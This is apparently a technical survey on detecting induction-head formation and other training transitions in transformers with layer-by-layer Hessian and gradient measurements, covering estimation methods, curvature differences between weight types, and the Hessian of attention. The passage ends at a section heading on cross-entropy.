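# Locating training transitions inside transformers with layer-by-layer curvature and gradient measurements

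## What does it mean to locate a training transition inside a transformer?

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token at every position. Almost all large language models are transformers. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in many small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how poorly the network predicted a batch of text. The loss falls smoothly for most of a run, but occasionally it falls much faster for a while because the network has begun to compute something new. In this report, a transition is a comparatively fast change during training in what a model computes.

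The weights of a transformer come in named groups, and locating a transition means identifying the layer, attention head or weight matrix in which it happens. The measurements discussed here are gradients (the slope of the loss) and curvature (how that slope changes), computed separately for each group of weights. They require no prior idea of what the network is learning. But the best-studied transition forms a mechanism that spans two layers, so it may not have a single location.

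### The parts of a transformer

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the description of a transformer that most researchers use. An embedding table replaces each token with a vector. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum with one vector per position, to which every later layer adds its output. A normalization step rescales the stream before it enters a layer. The output layer (or unembedding) turns the final vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

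Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). The attention part has several heads that run in parallel, each with four weight matrices. The query and key matrices, or QK weights, determine where the head attends. They turn stream vectors into queries and keys. The dot product of a query and a key is the attention logit, and a softmax converts the logits at a position into proportions that add up to one. The value and output matrices, or VO weights, determine what the head copies from the positions it attends to. The MLP works on each position separately, using two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

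Layers affect one another only through the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe the link between an earlier and a later layer as "virtual weights", the product of the earlier layer's output matrix and the later layer's input matrix. This product belongs to neither layer, which makes it harder to locate a transition in a single layer.

### The induction circuit and its transition

Consider the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", an example from Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* The letters are items, the digits are their labels, and the right continuation is 0, because 0 followed A the first time. An induction circuit finds this answer in two steps:

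1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head at the second position attends one step back and adds to the stream, at the position of the 0, the information that an A came just before.
2. In a later layer, an induction head at the final A forms a query for "A". The key at the second position now carries the added information, so query and key match. The head attends to the 0 and its VO weights copy it into the prediction.

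According to Elhage and colleagues, an induction head's key comes from tokens shifted one place back. An ordinary one-layer transformer has no earlier head to do the shifting and does not form induction heads.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters through training, one run per model. They measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this advantage stayed below 0.15 nats (a unit of loss) at first, rose to about 0.4 within a narrow window, and then hardly changed. The window fell at roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens, or 1 to 3 billion in the small models. Induction heads formed in the same window. Olsson and colleagues detected them with a prefix-matching score, which they computed by showing the model a random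 sequence twice and measuring how much attention a head gave, from each token in the second copy, to the token that followed its first occurrence. The training loss curve had a visible bump in this window, the only part of the curve that was not convex. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

The evidence so far shows that the changes coincide in time across many models. Olsson and colleagues also ran two experiments that intervened on the models. In the first, they altered the architecture so that each head could blend the previous token's key into the current one, which removes the need for a separate previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models went through the transition, and two-layer models went through it earlier. In the second, they removed single heads from small trained models and found that, in those without MLPs, almost all of the advantage on late tokens depended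 on induction heads. They had no such ablations for the full-scale models, and only about 15 snapshots of each, compared with 200 for the small ones. For large models, their data also doesn't rule out another explanation they raise, that the network may learn at this moment to combine layers in general, with induction heads as one result among several.

A later paper, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025), fits a formula in which induction heads appear after about 574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62) updates, where B is the number of sequences per batch and C is the number of tokens per sequence. Model size, from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, made no significant difference. With 1,024-token sequences, the formula puts the transition near update 2,800 (46 million tokens) for a batch of 16 and near update 780 (about 400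 million tokens) for a batch of 512. Many public training records therefore start too late to capture it. For instance, the first regular checkpoint of the OLMo models comes after 4 billion tokens, when the heads have probably already formed.

### Gradient, Hessian and blocks

Let L be the loss and θ the list of all weights. The gradient is the list of first derivatives of L, one per weight. The Hessian H is the square matrix of second derivatives, with entries ∂²L/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ, and it describes curvature. A parameter block is any chosen group of weights, such as one query matrix, one head or one layer. Sorting the weights by parameter block divides the Hessian into a grid of blocks. Each diagonal block involves only the weights of one parameter block. Off-diagonal blocks pair weights from different parameter blocks, and one that pairs two different layers is a cross-layer block.

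Two numbers commonly summarize the Hessian, H. Its trace, which is the sum of its eigenvalues and also of its diagonal entries, measures total curvature. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature along the most sharply curved direction. "Sharpness" can refer to either number, and sometimes to the trace divided by the number of parameters, so the word needs a qualifier. The traces of the diagonal blocks add up exactly to the trace of H, so we can divide total curvature among layers. We can't divide the largest eigenvalue this way. A diagonal block's largest eigenvalue can never exceed that of H, and may be much smaller.

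A loss with only two weights shows what goes missing. Let a be the weight of a first layer and b the weight of a second, let the network's output be their product ab, and let the target be 1, so that L = ½(ab − 1)². The diagonal block of a is b², the diagonal block of b is a², and the cross-layer block is 2ab − 1. Suppose training takes the weights from near (0, 0) to (1, 1):

| Weights (a, b) | Loss | Gradient for each weight | Each diagonal block | Cross-layer block | Eigenvalues of H |
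|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 and −1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.28 | −0.375 | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.75 and −0.25 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 and 0 |

A diagonal block gives the exact curvature of the loss when one weight moves and the other stays fixed. At (0, 0) this curvature is zero, because the loss stays at 0.5 when either weight moves alone. The loss falls if both weights move in the same direction, but only the −1 in the Hessian's cross-layer block reflects this. At (1, 1) each diagonal block is 1, while the curvature is 2 when the weights rise together and 0 when one rises as the other falls.

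The starting point is plausible as a simplified picture of the induction circuit. Singh and colleagues presume that neither a previous-token head nor an induction head reduces the loss by itself. Their small transformers, trained on sequences like the one above, stayed at 50% accuracy, choosing randomly between the two labels in the context, before the loss suddenly dropped. Singh and colleagues suggest that this plateau may be a saddle point, as (0, 0) is here.

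### Two sources of curvature

The loss depends on the weights by way of the network's output, and the chain rule accordingly splits every block of the Hessian into two terms. For weight matrices Wᵢ and Wⱼ and output F,

H(Wᵢ, Wⱼ) = Jᵢᵀ M Jⱼ + Σₖ gₖ · ∂²Fₖ/∂Wᵢ∂Wⱼ.

Here Jᵢ holds the first derivatives of the output with respect to Wᵢ, M holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the output, and gₖ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the k-th output. The left-hand term is the outer-product Hessian, also called the Gauss-Newton term, and the right-hand term is the functional Hessian. Since gₖ depends on the current error, the functional Hessian shrinks as the fit becomes exact.

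In the two-weight example, the outer-product Hessian has diagonal entries b² and a² and off-diagonal entries ab. The functional Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and ab − 1 in the off-diagonal entries. At (0, 0), the outer-product Hessian is zero, so all the curvature comes from the cross-layer entries of the functional Hessian. At (1, 1), the functional Hessian is zero.

Real networks partly share this pattern. Ormaniec, Dangel and Singh (2024), in *What Does It Mean to Be a Transformer?*, recall that the diagonal blocks of the functional Hessian are zero in plain MLPs with piecewise-linear activations. They prove that in a single self-attention layer the value matrix's block is also zero, but the query and key blocks are not, for reasons covered in a later section. *Closing the Curvature Gap* (2025) applies the same two-term formula to a full transformer block. In a deep transformer the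 zeros need not be exact, because later layers respond nonlinearly to what earlier ones add. Even so, curvature restricted to one block can omit most of the functional Hessian, which is a substantial omission early in training, when errors are large.

### How to measure a block without writing it down

Nobody forms these Hessian matrices in full. *Hessian of Perplexity for Large Language Models by PyTorch autograd (Open Source)* (Ilin, 2025) studies OPT-125M, a small language model by current standards. One of its query matrices has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights, so the Hessian's diagonal block for that matrix alone has about 350 billion entries. Ilin computed exact Hessians only for pieces such as a single row of the query matrix.

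The Hessian-vector product avoids having to store the Hessian H. For any vector v, Hv equals the gradient of the number (∇L)ᵀv, so a second backward pass through the network computes it without forming H. Dangel, Eschenhagen and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite measurements of two to four times the computing time of a gradient and two to three times the memory. To measure a diagonal block, we set v to zero outside the chosen weights and keep only the matching entries of Hv. The remaining entries, which a layer-by-layer analysis discards, are the product of v with the cross-layer blocks and require no extra computation.

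Hutchinson's method uses such products to estimate the trace of H. It computes vᵀHv for many vectors v of random signs and averages the results. Each diagonal entry of H contributes fully because (±1)² = 1, while each off-diagonal entry gets a random sign and averages out over many draws. In the two-weight example at (0, 0), v = (1, 1) gives −2 and v = (1, −1) gives +2. Their mean is 0, the correct trace, and the cross-layer curvature affects only the spread between draws. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (Gai, Huang and Wu, 2026) follows a typical procedure, with ten random vectors, the same fixed validation batches for every model, and a final division by the number of parameters.

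The simplest tool for finding the largest eigenvalue is power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by H until it lines up with the dominant direction. It finds the eigenvalue of greatest magnitude, which may be negative, and when two are tied in magnitude, as at (0, 0), it doesn't converge to either. The Lanczos method keeps all the successive products and reduces H to the small space they span. The eigenvalues of the reduced matrix approximate the largest and smallest eigenvalues of H. Repeating these calculations at every training step takes a lot of computation. *Taming Curvature* (2026) reduces the computation by starting each power iteration from the previous step's eigenvector, which relies on this direction changing slowly. The proof assumes a gap between the top eigenvalue and the next, which may not persist through a transition.

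Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, describe a more mundane obstacle, which is that fast attention code such as Flash Attention usually lacks the second derivatives that Hessian-vector products require. Most studies of the largest eigenvalue have used models with around 10 million parameters. Kalra and colleagues instead find the smallest step along the optimizer's current update that increases the loss, and use 2 divided by that step size as the curvature. This takes only five or six forward passes, and they applied it to models with up to 7 billion parameters. Because the method gives one number for the whole model, it can help show when a change happened but not where in the model.

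The shortcut that takes the least compute uses squared gradients. The Fisher matrix averages the outer product of each example's gradient with itself, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, it equals the outer-product Hessian, as *Towards Guided Descent* (2025) explains. In practice, people often use the true labels instead, which gives the empirical Fisher. Its trace is the average squared length of the per-example gradients. According to *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014), the empirical Fisher is in general neither the Fisher nor the Gauss-Newton matrix. The two-weight example shows the difference, since at (1, 1) the squared gradient is 0 while each diagonal block is 1.

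*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) estimates the Hessian trace from squared gradients, an estimate it says holds at a local minimum when the model is well calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. Induction heads form early in training, far from any minimum, and *Towards Guided Descent* notes that the empirical Fisher can differ significantly from the true Fisher during this period. A per-layer "curvature" computed from squared gradients during a transition is therefore better read as a gradient statistic.

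### Timing, place and cause

Suppose the Hessian trace of one layer jumps while induction heads form. Someone could draw three conclusions from this, each requiring different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the statistic changes when the transition happens. Even this can mislead, because curvature also changes with the learning rate. Kalra and colleagues tracked the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, rescaled by the optimizer's per-weight step sizes, in GPT-style transformers. This value fell while the learning rate warmed up, held steady while the rate was constant, and rose when the rate decayed. In the small models of Olsson and colleagues, the warm-up lasted until 1.5 billion tokens and the transition ran from 1 to 3 billion, so a change in curvature in those runs could have come from either the learning rate or the transition.

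Locating a transition in one part of the network is a stronger claim, because it requires the statistic to change most there. Testing it means comparing blocks that differ in size and scale, which raises its own problems. The claim also assumes that one part stands out. In the two-weight example, both diagonal blocks go from 0 to 1 together, so they show when the change happens but not where. Redundancy can also leave a transition without a single head as its location. Singh and colleagues found several induction heads in the second layer of one small transformer. The strongest reached about 98% accuracy with all the other heads in that layer switched off, and the others reached about 98% without it.

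The causal claim is that the transition happens because of what this part does. A series of checkpoints cannot establish this, because the layer that changes most may only be reacting to a change elsewhere. Singh and colleagues make this criticism of earlier work and respond by clamping, which means holding chosen activations at set values throughout training. Removing a head after training shows what the finished model relies on, which may differ from what the transition required. When Singh and colleagues trained the network with only one second-layer head active, each head learned the task by itself, though somewhat later than the full network did. The transition therefore did not require the head that the finished model relied on most.

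A successful localization must start with a date for the transition that does not depend on the statistic under test. The prefix-matching score can supply this date if checkpoints are frequent enough to resolve the transition window. The statistic should then change more in the named block than in other blocks, after correcting for scale, and more than it does in the same block when no transition occurs. Aoyama and colleagues provide a control for the second comparison. They suppressed induction heads entirely by training on contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, without changing the architecture. If a different batch size shifts the transition, the change in the statistic should shift with it. Intervening on the block during training should delay or prevent the transition, while the same intervention on a comparable block should not. The method must also be able to identify a pair of blocks, which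 it cannot do using only the diagonal blocks of the curvature matrix.

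## How much does curvature differ between embedding, attention and MLP weights?

Curvature usually differs greatly between the blocks of a transformer, so a change in one block is only meaningful when compared with those differences. The curvature of query matrices, MLP matrices and the embedding table differs in shape before training starts. Early in training, the block types also settle into a lasting order by the size of their curvature. The two main studies of these differences aimed to improve optimizers and did not look for transitions, but their measurements show what a layer-by-layer search has to correct for.

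### Spectra of whole networks and of single blocks

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies the whole gradient by one learning rate, while the Adam optimizer sets the step size of every weight separately. SGD trains convolutional neural networks (CNNs), image models that slide small filters across a picture, about as well as Adam does, but it does much worse on transformers. To find out why, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared the Hessian spectra of transformers and CNNs in *Why Transformers Need Adam*. The spectrum of a matrix is the set of its eigenvalues, usually drawn as a histogram.

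The full Hessian's spectrum didn't explain this. In both kinds of network, it was roughly symmetric around zero at initialization, and training then removed most of the negative eigenvalues, leaving a dense bulk with some outliers.

A full spectrum doesn't show which weights its eigenvalues belong to. Zhang and colleagues built two small problems, each with three blocks and the same nine eigenvalues. In the first, the blocks hold {1, 2, 3}, {99, 100, 101} and {4998, 4999, 5000}. In the second, each block holds one small, one medium and one large value. Plain gradient descent did much worse than Adam on the first problem but about as well on the second.

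They then measured the diagonal blocks of real networks separately, using the partition that comes with the PyTorch software. Each query, key, value or MLP matrix is one block, and so is the embedding table. Their method, stochastic Lanczos quadrature, extends the Lanczos calculation from the largest eigenvalues to the whole spectrum:

1. Draw a random vector over the weights of one block and run 100 Lanczos steps with that diagonal block.
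2. Take the eigenvalues of the resulting small matrix, each with a weight that estimates how much of the spectrum lies near it.
3. Replace each eigenvalue with a narrow bell curve, and average the result over ten random vectors.

Two blocks are compared by the Jensen-Shannon distance between their smoothed spectra, which measures how far the two distributions lie from their average. The table gives the mean distance over all pairs of measured blocks. All the networks are untrained except GPT-2, which is pretrained.

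| Network | Kind | Mean distance between blocks |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, VGG16 | CNNs | about 0.1 each |
| GPT-2, pretrained | language transformer | 18.8 |
| MLP-Mixer | image model built from MLPs | 34.9 |
| BERT | language transformer | 53.4 |
| GPT-2 | language transformer | 83.2 |
| ViT-base | image transformer | 286.4 |

The gap between CNNs and transformers is too large to be an artifact of the method, but I would not rely much on the exact values.

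The standard Jensen-Shannon distance cannot exceed 1, so these numbers are on some other scale, and their ranking is more informative than their ratios. They also depend on the settings. With one random vector, ten Lanczos steps, half the blocks and a smaller batch, BERT scored 98.8 and ResNet18 scored 0.36. Repeating the measurements on the large transformers would have taken too much compute, so the values have no error bars. For GPT-2, the measured blocks came from the embedding layer, the output layer and four of the twelve layers in between.

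Zhang and colleagues divided each block's plotted spectrum by its tenth-largest eigenvalue to fit them all in one figure. Two blocks whose eigenvalues differed by a constant factor of 1,000 would therefore produce the same curve. The plots show that the blocks' spectra differ in shape, but not which block has the most curvature. The partition also puts all heads of a layer into the same query matrix, so a single unusual head would be hard to see.

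Most of these differences exist before training, so they can't be signs of a transition. They don't require attention, since they also appear in MLP-Mixer, which has no attention layers. The differences shrink with training. GPT-2's drop from 83.2 to 18.8 is imperfect evidence of this, because the pretrained model was measured on fine-tuning data and the untrained one on web text. ViT-base gives a cleaner comparison, because the differences between its blocks faded over a single training run.

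### Average curvature per weight

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Sharpness Disparity Principle in Transformers for Accelerating Language Model Pre-Training*, measured size instead of shape. They trained GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and a LLaMA model with about 250 million, and grouped the weights of all layers by type. Sharpness here means an average per parameter. In both models, the types came out in the same order:

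embedding ≪ QK < MLP < VO ≪ normalization

Normalization refers to the learned scale factors in the normalization layers. The order appeared within the first 1,000 of 50,000 training steps and lasted for the rest of the run. Ormaniec and colleagues link the gap between QK and VO weights to differences in how they depend on the input, which the next section covers.

The estimator behind this order needs only one gradient. Wang and colleagues replace the true next tokens with tokens drawn from the model's own predictions and compute the average gradient over a batch of B examples. For a block with N weights, the sharpness is then

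S = B · ‖gradient of the block‖² / N.

With labels drawn this way, each example's gradient averages to zero over repeated draws. The products of gradients from different examples therefore cancel on average, leaving only each example's squared gradient. Multiplying by B corrects for averaging over the batch. The expected result is the trace of the block's Fisher matrix divided by N. The block's outer-product Hessian has the same trace.

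This is sounder than squaring the ordinary training gradient, but S is still a squared gradient norm averaged per parameter, so it can never be negative. Because it omits the functional Hessian, it would miss the saddle in the two-weight example. *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025) reports that gradient norms are uneven across the same blocks, but S can't independently confirm that pattern.

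Dividing by N strongly affects the ranking. A normalization step in this GPT-2 has 768 scale factors, while the MLP of one layer has about 4.7 million weights. If the two had equal traces, the average for normalization would be 6,144 times higher. Normalization ranks first because its curvature per scale factor is high, but that rank is a poor guide to its share of total curvature. Curvature also varies widely around the embedding average, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the difference between rare and frequent tokens.

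Their theoretical explanation starts with a loss that depends on a product, y = x₁x₂⋯xₙ. The derivative of the loss with respect to xᵢ is proportional to y/xᵢ, so smaller factors have larger gradients. From similar reasoning they derive upper bounds on S that fall as the number of parameters and the size of the weights grow. The bounds are consistent with normalization being sharpest, but upper bounds alone can't prove an order, and these don't separate QK from VO. The bounds also suggest that S may drift simply because weights grow or shrink.

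Wang and colleagues found no clear trend with depth when they averaged sharpness by layer in a trained eight-layer LLaMA model. This result is useful for localization because it gives no reason to expect late layers to be sharper than early ones. But it comes from one small model, and averaging over a whole layer could hide opposite trends in the QK and MLP weights.

The sharpness order matters for training. After the learning-rate warm-up, Wang and colleagues kept the usual rate for normalization and raised it tenfold for embeddings, eightfold for QK, sixfold for MLPs and fourfold for VO. In the 250-million-parameter LLaMA model, the final loss fell from 2.834 to 2.784. Doubling the rate for normalization alone raised the loss slightly, to 2.837. Across models with up to 1.1 billion parameters, training with the blockwise rates reached a given loss in nearly half the steps. The best rates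 did not follow the sharpness order under Adam-mini, an optimizer with fewer separate step sizes, so sharpness is only a rough guide to learning rates.

### Where the block structure comes from

*On the Principles Behind Neural Network Optimizers* (Zhang, 2026), a doctoral thesis by the first author of the 2024 study, traces the block structure to the multiplication of large matrices. In a layer y = Wx, each output yᵢ depends only on row i of W, so weights in different rows interact only through later computations in the network. For a network with one hidden layer and random weights, Zhang and coauthors proved that these interactions become small as the number of output classes C grows. The ratio of the Hessian's squared size between rows to its squared size within a row falls as 1/C in the hidden layer and as 1/C² in the output layer.

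In a small transformer, most weight matrices showed this pattern, with one block per row. Query and key matrices instead had one block per head, because the heads compute attention separately. This supports measuring query and key curvature by head, which neither the 2024 study nor Wang and colleagues did.

The cross-layer entries also shrink during training in the one-hidden-layer network, where Zhang finds that they are roughly proportional to the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss. By this account, they matter most early in training, when induction heads form. The proportionality doesn't hold in general. In the two-weight example, the cross-layer block is still 1 at the minimum, where the loss is zero.

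*Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) also provides direct evidence against treating the Hessians of large language models as nearly block-diagonal. Granziol and Juarev computed products with the full Hessian for models with up to 100 billion parameters and report that common block-diagonal approximations can have errors as large as the quantity they approximate, even in mid-sized models. Zhang cites an experiment in which an optimizer that ignored cross-layer curvature performed almost as well as one that used it. These results are compatible because an approximation can be good enough to choose training steps and still describe the Hessian poorly. Locating transitions within a model requires an accurate description of the Hessian, so the optimizer result does not justify using a block-diagonal approximation for that purpose.

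The differences in curvature between blocks offer at least a partial explanation of Adam's advantage. A single learning rate must be small enough for the most sharply curved block, which makes it too small for the flat ones. Adam avoids this by adapting the step for each weight. For a simplified version of Adam on block-diagonal quadratic problems, Zhang and colleagues proved that convergence time depends on the spread of eigenvalues within each block and a factor set by the starting point, rather than on the spread across the whole network. Zhang is more cautious about CNNs, whose Hessians may not have the same block structure, and considers it largely an open question why Adam has no advantage there. The developers of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a large language model, cite this work and trained the model with a version of the Muon optimizer that treats each head separately.

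### What counts as a departure from the baseline

Suppose the average sharpness of a model's VO weights rises from 10 to 12 during a transition, while that of its QK weights rises from 1 to 2. The QK sharpness doubles while the VO sharpness grows by only 20%, although the VO increase is larger in absolute terms. VO weights are usually sharper to begin with, so ranking the blocks by sharpness at a single checkpoint would put VO first whether or not a transition had taken place.

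It helps to write the logarithm of a block's sharpness as a sum:

log S(block, time) = usual level for its type + change shared by all blocks + departure of this block.

Wang and colleagues measured the usual level of curvature for each type of weight. Curvature also changes across all blocks together, for example when the learning rate falls. Only a block's departure from both the usual level and the shared change can mark a transition in that particular block. Comparing a QK matrix with the QK matrices of other layers removes most of the usual level, though differences in weight scale can remain, as a later section explains.

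Zhang trained a small transformer on tokens with very unequal frequencies. In the output layer, the Hessian blocks of different tokens were similar at initialization but diverged during training, in line with how often each token occurred. Someone searching for transitions could mistake this frequency effect for a new ability forming in the output layer.

Averaging can also hide a real change in a single head. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each. If all heads start with equal sharpness and one head's sharpness doubles, the average for its layer's QK weights rises by about 8%, and the average for all QK weights in the model rises by 0.7%. So the curves of Wang and colleagues could look steady while an induction head formed.

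Timing is a further problem for induction heads. Wang and colleagues trained on batches of 480 sequences with 1,024 tokens each. By Aoyama and colleagues' formula, induction heads should form near step 800 with these settings. The sharpness order emerged somewhere in the first 1,000 steps, which were also the learning-rate warm-up. The baseline was therefore probably still forming when the transition happened, so the later, stable part of the run can't serve as the baseline. Aoyama and colleagues' short-context control, run with the same warm-up and measured at the same steps, would be a better one.

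## Why do query and key weights curve differently from value and output weights?

Value and output weights act directly on a head's output, so doubling the value matrix doubles the output. Query and key weights act only through the softmax, which responds strongly when a head divides its attention between tokens and hardly at all when nearly all the attention goes to one. The curvature of the query and key weights (QK curvature) therefore depends on how a head distributes its attention, which changes when an induction head forms. The formulas for a single attention layer suggest that QK curvature can peak in the middle of a transition and be small again afterwards.

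### The Hessian of one attention layer

Let X be a matrix with one row per token. Ormaniec and colleagues derived the exact Hessian of a layer with a single head,

F = A X W_V, where A = softmax(X W_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ / √dₖ).

W_Q, W_K and W_V are the query, key and value matrices, dₖ is the length of a query vector, and each row of A holds the attention proportions of one position. The loss is the mean squared difference between F and a target. A real head also has an output matrix, which we can treat as part of W_V for now.

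Most of the Hessian follows from two first derivatives. Take one position, and let aⱼ be the proportion of its attention that goes to token j, whose vector is xⱼ. The head multiplies the mean m = Σⱼ aⱼxⱼ by W_V, so the derivative of the output with respect to W_V contains only m. If we change the position's query vector q instead, attention moves between tokens, and the output changes at the rate

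∂F/∂q = W_Vᵀ C W_K / √dₖ, where C = Σⱼ aⱼ (xⱼ − m)(xⱼ − m)ᵀ.

C, the covariance matrix of the attended tokens, measures their spread. The tokens must have different keys, or every query would weight them equally. They must also have different values, or the head's output would be the same whichever tokens it attended to.

The table lists what goes into each block. The functional parts also contain the current error. The key block mirrors the query block.

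| Block | Outer-product Hessian | Functional Hessian | Powers of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | mean, twice | zero | 2 |
| Query | spread, W_V and W_K, each twice | third moment, W_V, W_K twice | 6 and 5 |
| Query-key | spread and W_V twice, W_Q and W_K once | third moment, W_V, W_Q, W_K; plus a term with spread and W_V | 6, 5 and 3 |
| Value-query | mean, spread, W_V, W_K | spread, W_K | 4 and 3 |

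The functional part of the Hessian's value block is zero because the output is linear in W_V. The remaining part is the Hessian of an ordinary linear layer whose input is the attention-weighted mean of the tokens.

The query block has both an outer-product part and a functional part. The outer-product part is the square of the derivative above, so the key and value weights each appear twice, along with the softmax's first derivatives, which produce the spread. The functional part contains the softmax's second derivatives and can be negative. Because the key weights appear squared, multiplying the query weights by a constant and dividing the key weights by the same constant changes this block without changing what the head computes. The next section discusses this problem.

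The query-key block has an additional functional term because an attention logit is a product of a query and a key, just as the output of the two-weight example was the product ab. Ormaniec and colleagues isolate this term and show that its eigenvalues come in pairs, +λ and −λ, each repeated dₖ times. The two-weight example had the same structure at (0, 0), with eigenvalues 1 and −1. If we treat a head's query and key matrices as one parameter block, this term affects the block's eigenvalues but not its trace, because each pair sums to zero.

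Only the value-query block has a functional part that doesn't contain W_V. When the value weights are zero, this part can therefore be nonzero even though the whole query block is zero, which matters at the start of training.

When a head has separate value and output matrices, the two behave like a two-layer linear network, so the functional Hessian is zero within each matrix's own block but not in the block that pairs them. Heads in the same layer add their outputs, so the functional Hessian between them is zero. Treating each head as one parameter block therefore discards only outer-product terms within a single layer, although later layers can add functional terms.

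### Attention moments

The attention proportions of one position form a probability distribution over tokens, and Ormaniec and colleagues describe the Hessian by the moments of that distribution. The first moment is the mean m and the second is the spread C. The third,

Σⱼ aⱼ (xⱼ − m) ⊗ (xⱼ − m) ⊗ (xⱼ − m),

measures how lopsided the distribution is around its mean (⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next). Value curvature depends on the first moment, the outer-product part of QK curvature on the second, and the functional part of the query block on the third.

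If a head attends to a single token, the mean m is that token's vector. Every difference xⱼ − m with nonzero weight is then zero, so the second and third moments vanish, and so does the QK curvature. The value curvature does not vanish, because m is now a full token vector, and it has probably grown. The mean of 100 unrelated vectors of equal length has about a hundredth of the squared length of one of them, so value curvature tends to rise as attention narrows.

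A head can lose QK curvature when its attention is concentrated, but also when all the attended tokens have the same vector, because their spread is then zero however evenly the head attends to them. Ormaniec and colleagues note that at initialization, when attention barely depends on the data, the QK contribution is lower for sequences of similar words. A low reading can therefore come from a head that has specialized completely or from one that has not begun to specialize.

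The gradient of the query and key weights also vanishes when attention goes entirely to one token. *Echo* (2026) includes a short proof that the head's output then stops responding to the query, because the covariance factor of the softmax is zero. *Eureka-Moments in Transformers* (2023) uses the same property to explain vanishing gradients in query and key matrices. If both the gradient and the outer-product curvature of a head's QK weights have collapsed, the two measurements therefore reflect one effect and aren't independent evidence.

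### An illustration with one head

In a made-up example, a head puts attention weight p on the right token, whose value is 1, and spreads the rest over tokens whose value is 0. The output is then p, and with a target of 1 the loss is ½(p − 1)².

Let s be the attention logit of the right token and p its attention weight. The softmax gives dp/ds = p(1 − p), so the outer-product curvature with respect to the logit is (p(1 − p))². With respect to the right token's value, it is p².

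| Weight p | Logit, outer-product | Value, outer-product | Logit, functional | Logit, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | −0.0096 | −0.0095 |
| 0.14 | 0.0145 | 0.0196 | −0.0746 | −0.0601 |
| 0.50 | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |

If p rises from 0.01 to 0.99 during a transition, the outer-product curvature of the logit grows by a factor of more than 600 and then returns to its starting level, while that of the value rises throughout. Comparing one checkpoint from before the transition with one from after it would therefore show no change in QK curvature, even though the head's attention pattern had changed completely. Frequent checkpoints matter more for QK weights than for VO weights for this reason.

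The functional term changes this result early on, when p is small. It is the error times the second derivative of the output, (p − 1) · p(1 − p)(1 − 2p). At p = 0.01 it is 98 times as large as the outer-product term and has the opposite sign. The sum of the two terms, p(1 − p)²(3p − 1), is negative until p reaches 1/3. It is lowest near p = 0.14 and peaks at about 0.077 near p = 0.61.

An estimate based on the Fisher matrix would therefore show a single bump, while the full Hessian would show a dip followed by a bump. In the dip, the curvature is negative, so the slope gets steeper as the logit rises, as we would expect when the loss leaves a plateau.

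The functional term shrinks as the error shrinks. It can also average out while individual errors are still large, if they are positive as often as negative in similar contexts. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) points out that researchers often drop this term. Dropping it is risky here because induction heads form early in training.

### When the values are not yet learned

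In the example, the right token already had the right value. Suppose instead that its value is also 0, so no token is useful yet. Shifting attention then doesn't change the output, so the logit's curvature is exactly zero, including the functional part. The value has curvature p², or 0.0001 at p = 0.01. The entry that pairs the value with the logit is −p(1 − p), or −0.0099, which is 99 times as large in magnitude and comes entirely from the functional Hessian. This entry belongs to the value-query block, and its negative sign means that raising the value and the logit together lowers the loss more than the sum of their separate effects.

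Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, studied a model that has to solve both problems at once. It sees T random vectors with d entries each and must multiply the last one by an unknown matrix. It has one learnable attention score per position and one learnable matrix. Under mild assumptions, only two numbers matter during training. One is w, the matrix's progress toward the correct one, and the other is Δa, the advantage of the last position's score over the rest. Both start at zero. Near the start, gradient descent with very small steps follows

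dw/dt ≈ (1 + Δa) / (T√d), dΔa/dt ≈ w / (T√d).

Each variable speeds up the other but not itself. In the Hessian, the diagonal entries are negligible and the off-diagonal ones are about −1/(T√d). (In the full equations, w has a diagonal entry that is smaller than the off-diagonal ones by a factor of √d.) The loss plateaus for a time roughly proportional to T√d, apart from a logarithmic factor, and then drops sharply. Simulations of the toy model matched this closely.

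This start is not quite a saddle point, since w has a small gradient from the beginning. But measuring the value and attention parameters separately would show almost no curvature during the plateau, even though the interaction between them determines how long it lasts. This interaction is inside a single head, so the eigenvalues of one parameter block containing all the head's matrices would capture it. They would not capture the interaction between the two layers of an induction circuit.

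Zucchet and colleagues also trained two-layer transformers with four heads per layer on a more realistic version of the task. The plateau again grew with sequence length T and vector size d, but the exponents were about 0.80 for T and 1.29 for d instead of 1 and 0.5. The optimizer, the architecture and details of the task all affected these exponents. So the toy model seems to capture why there is a plateau, but it doesn't reliably predict when a transformer will leave it.

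### What changes under cross-entropy

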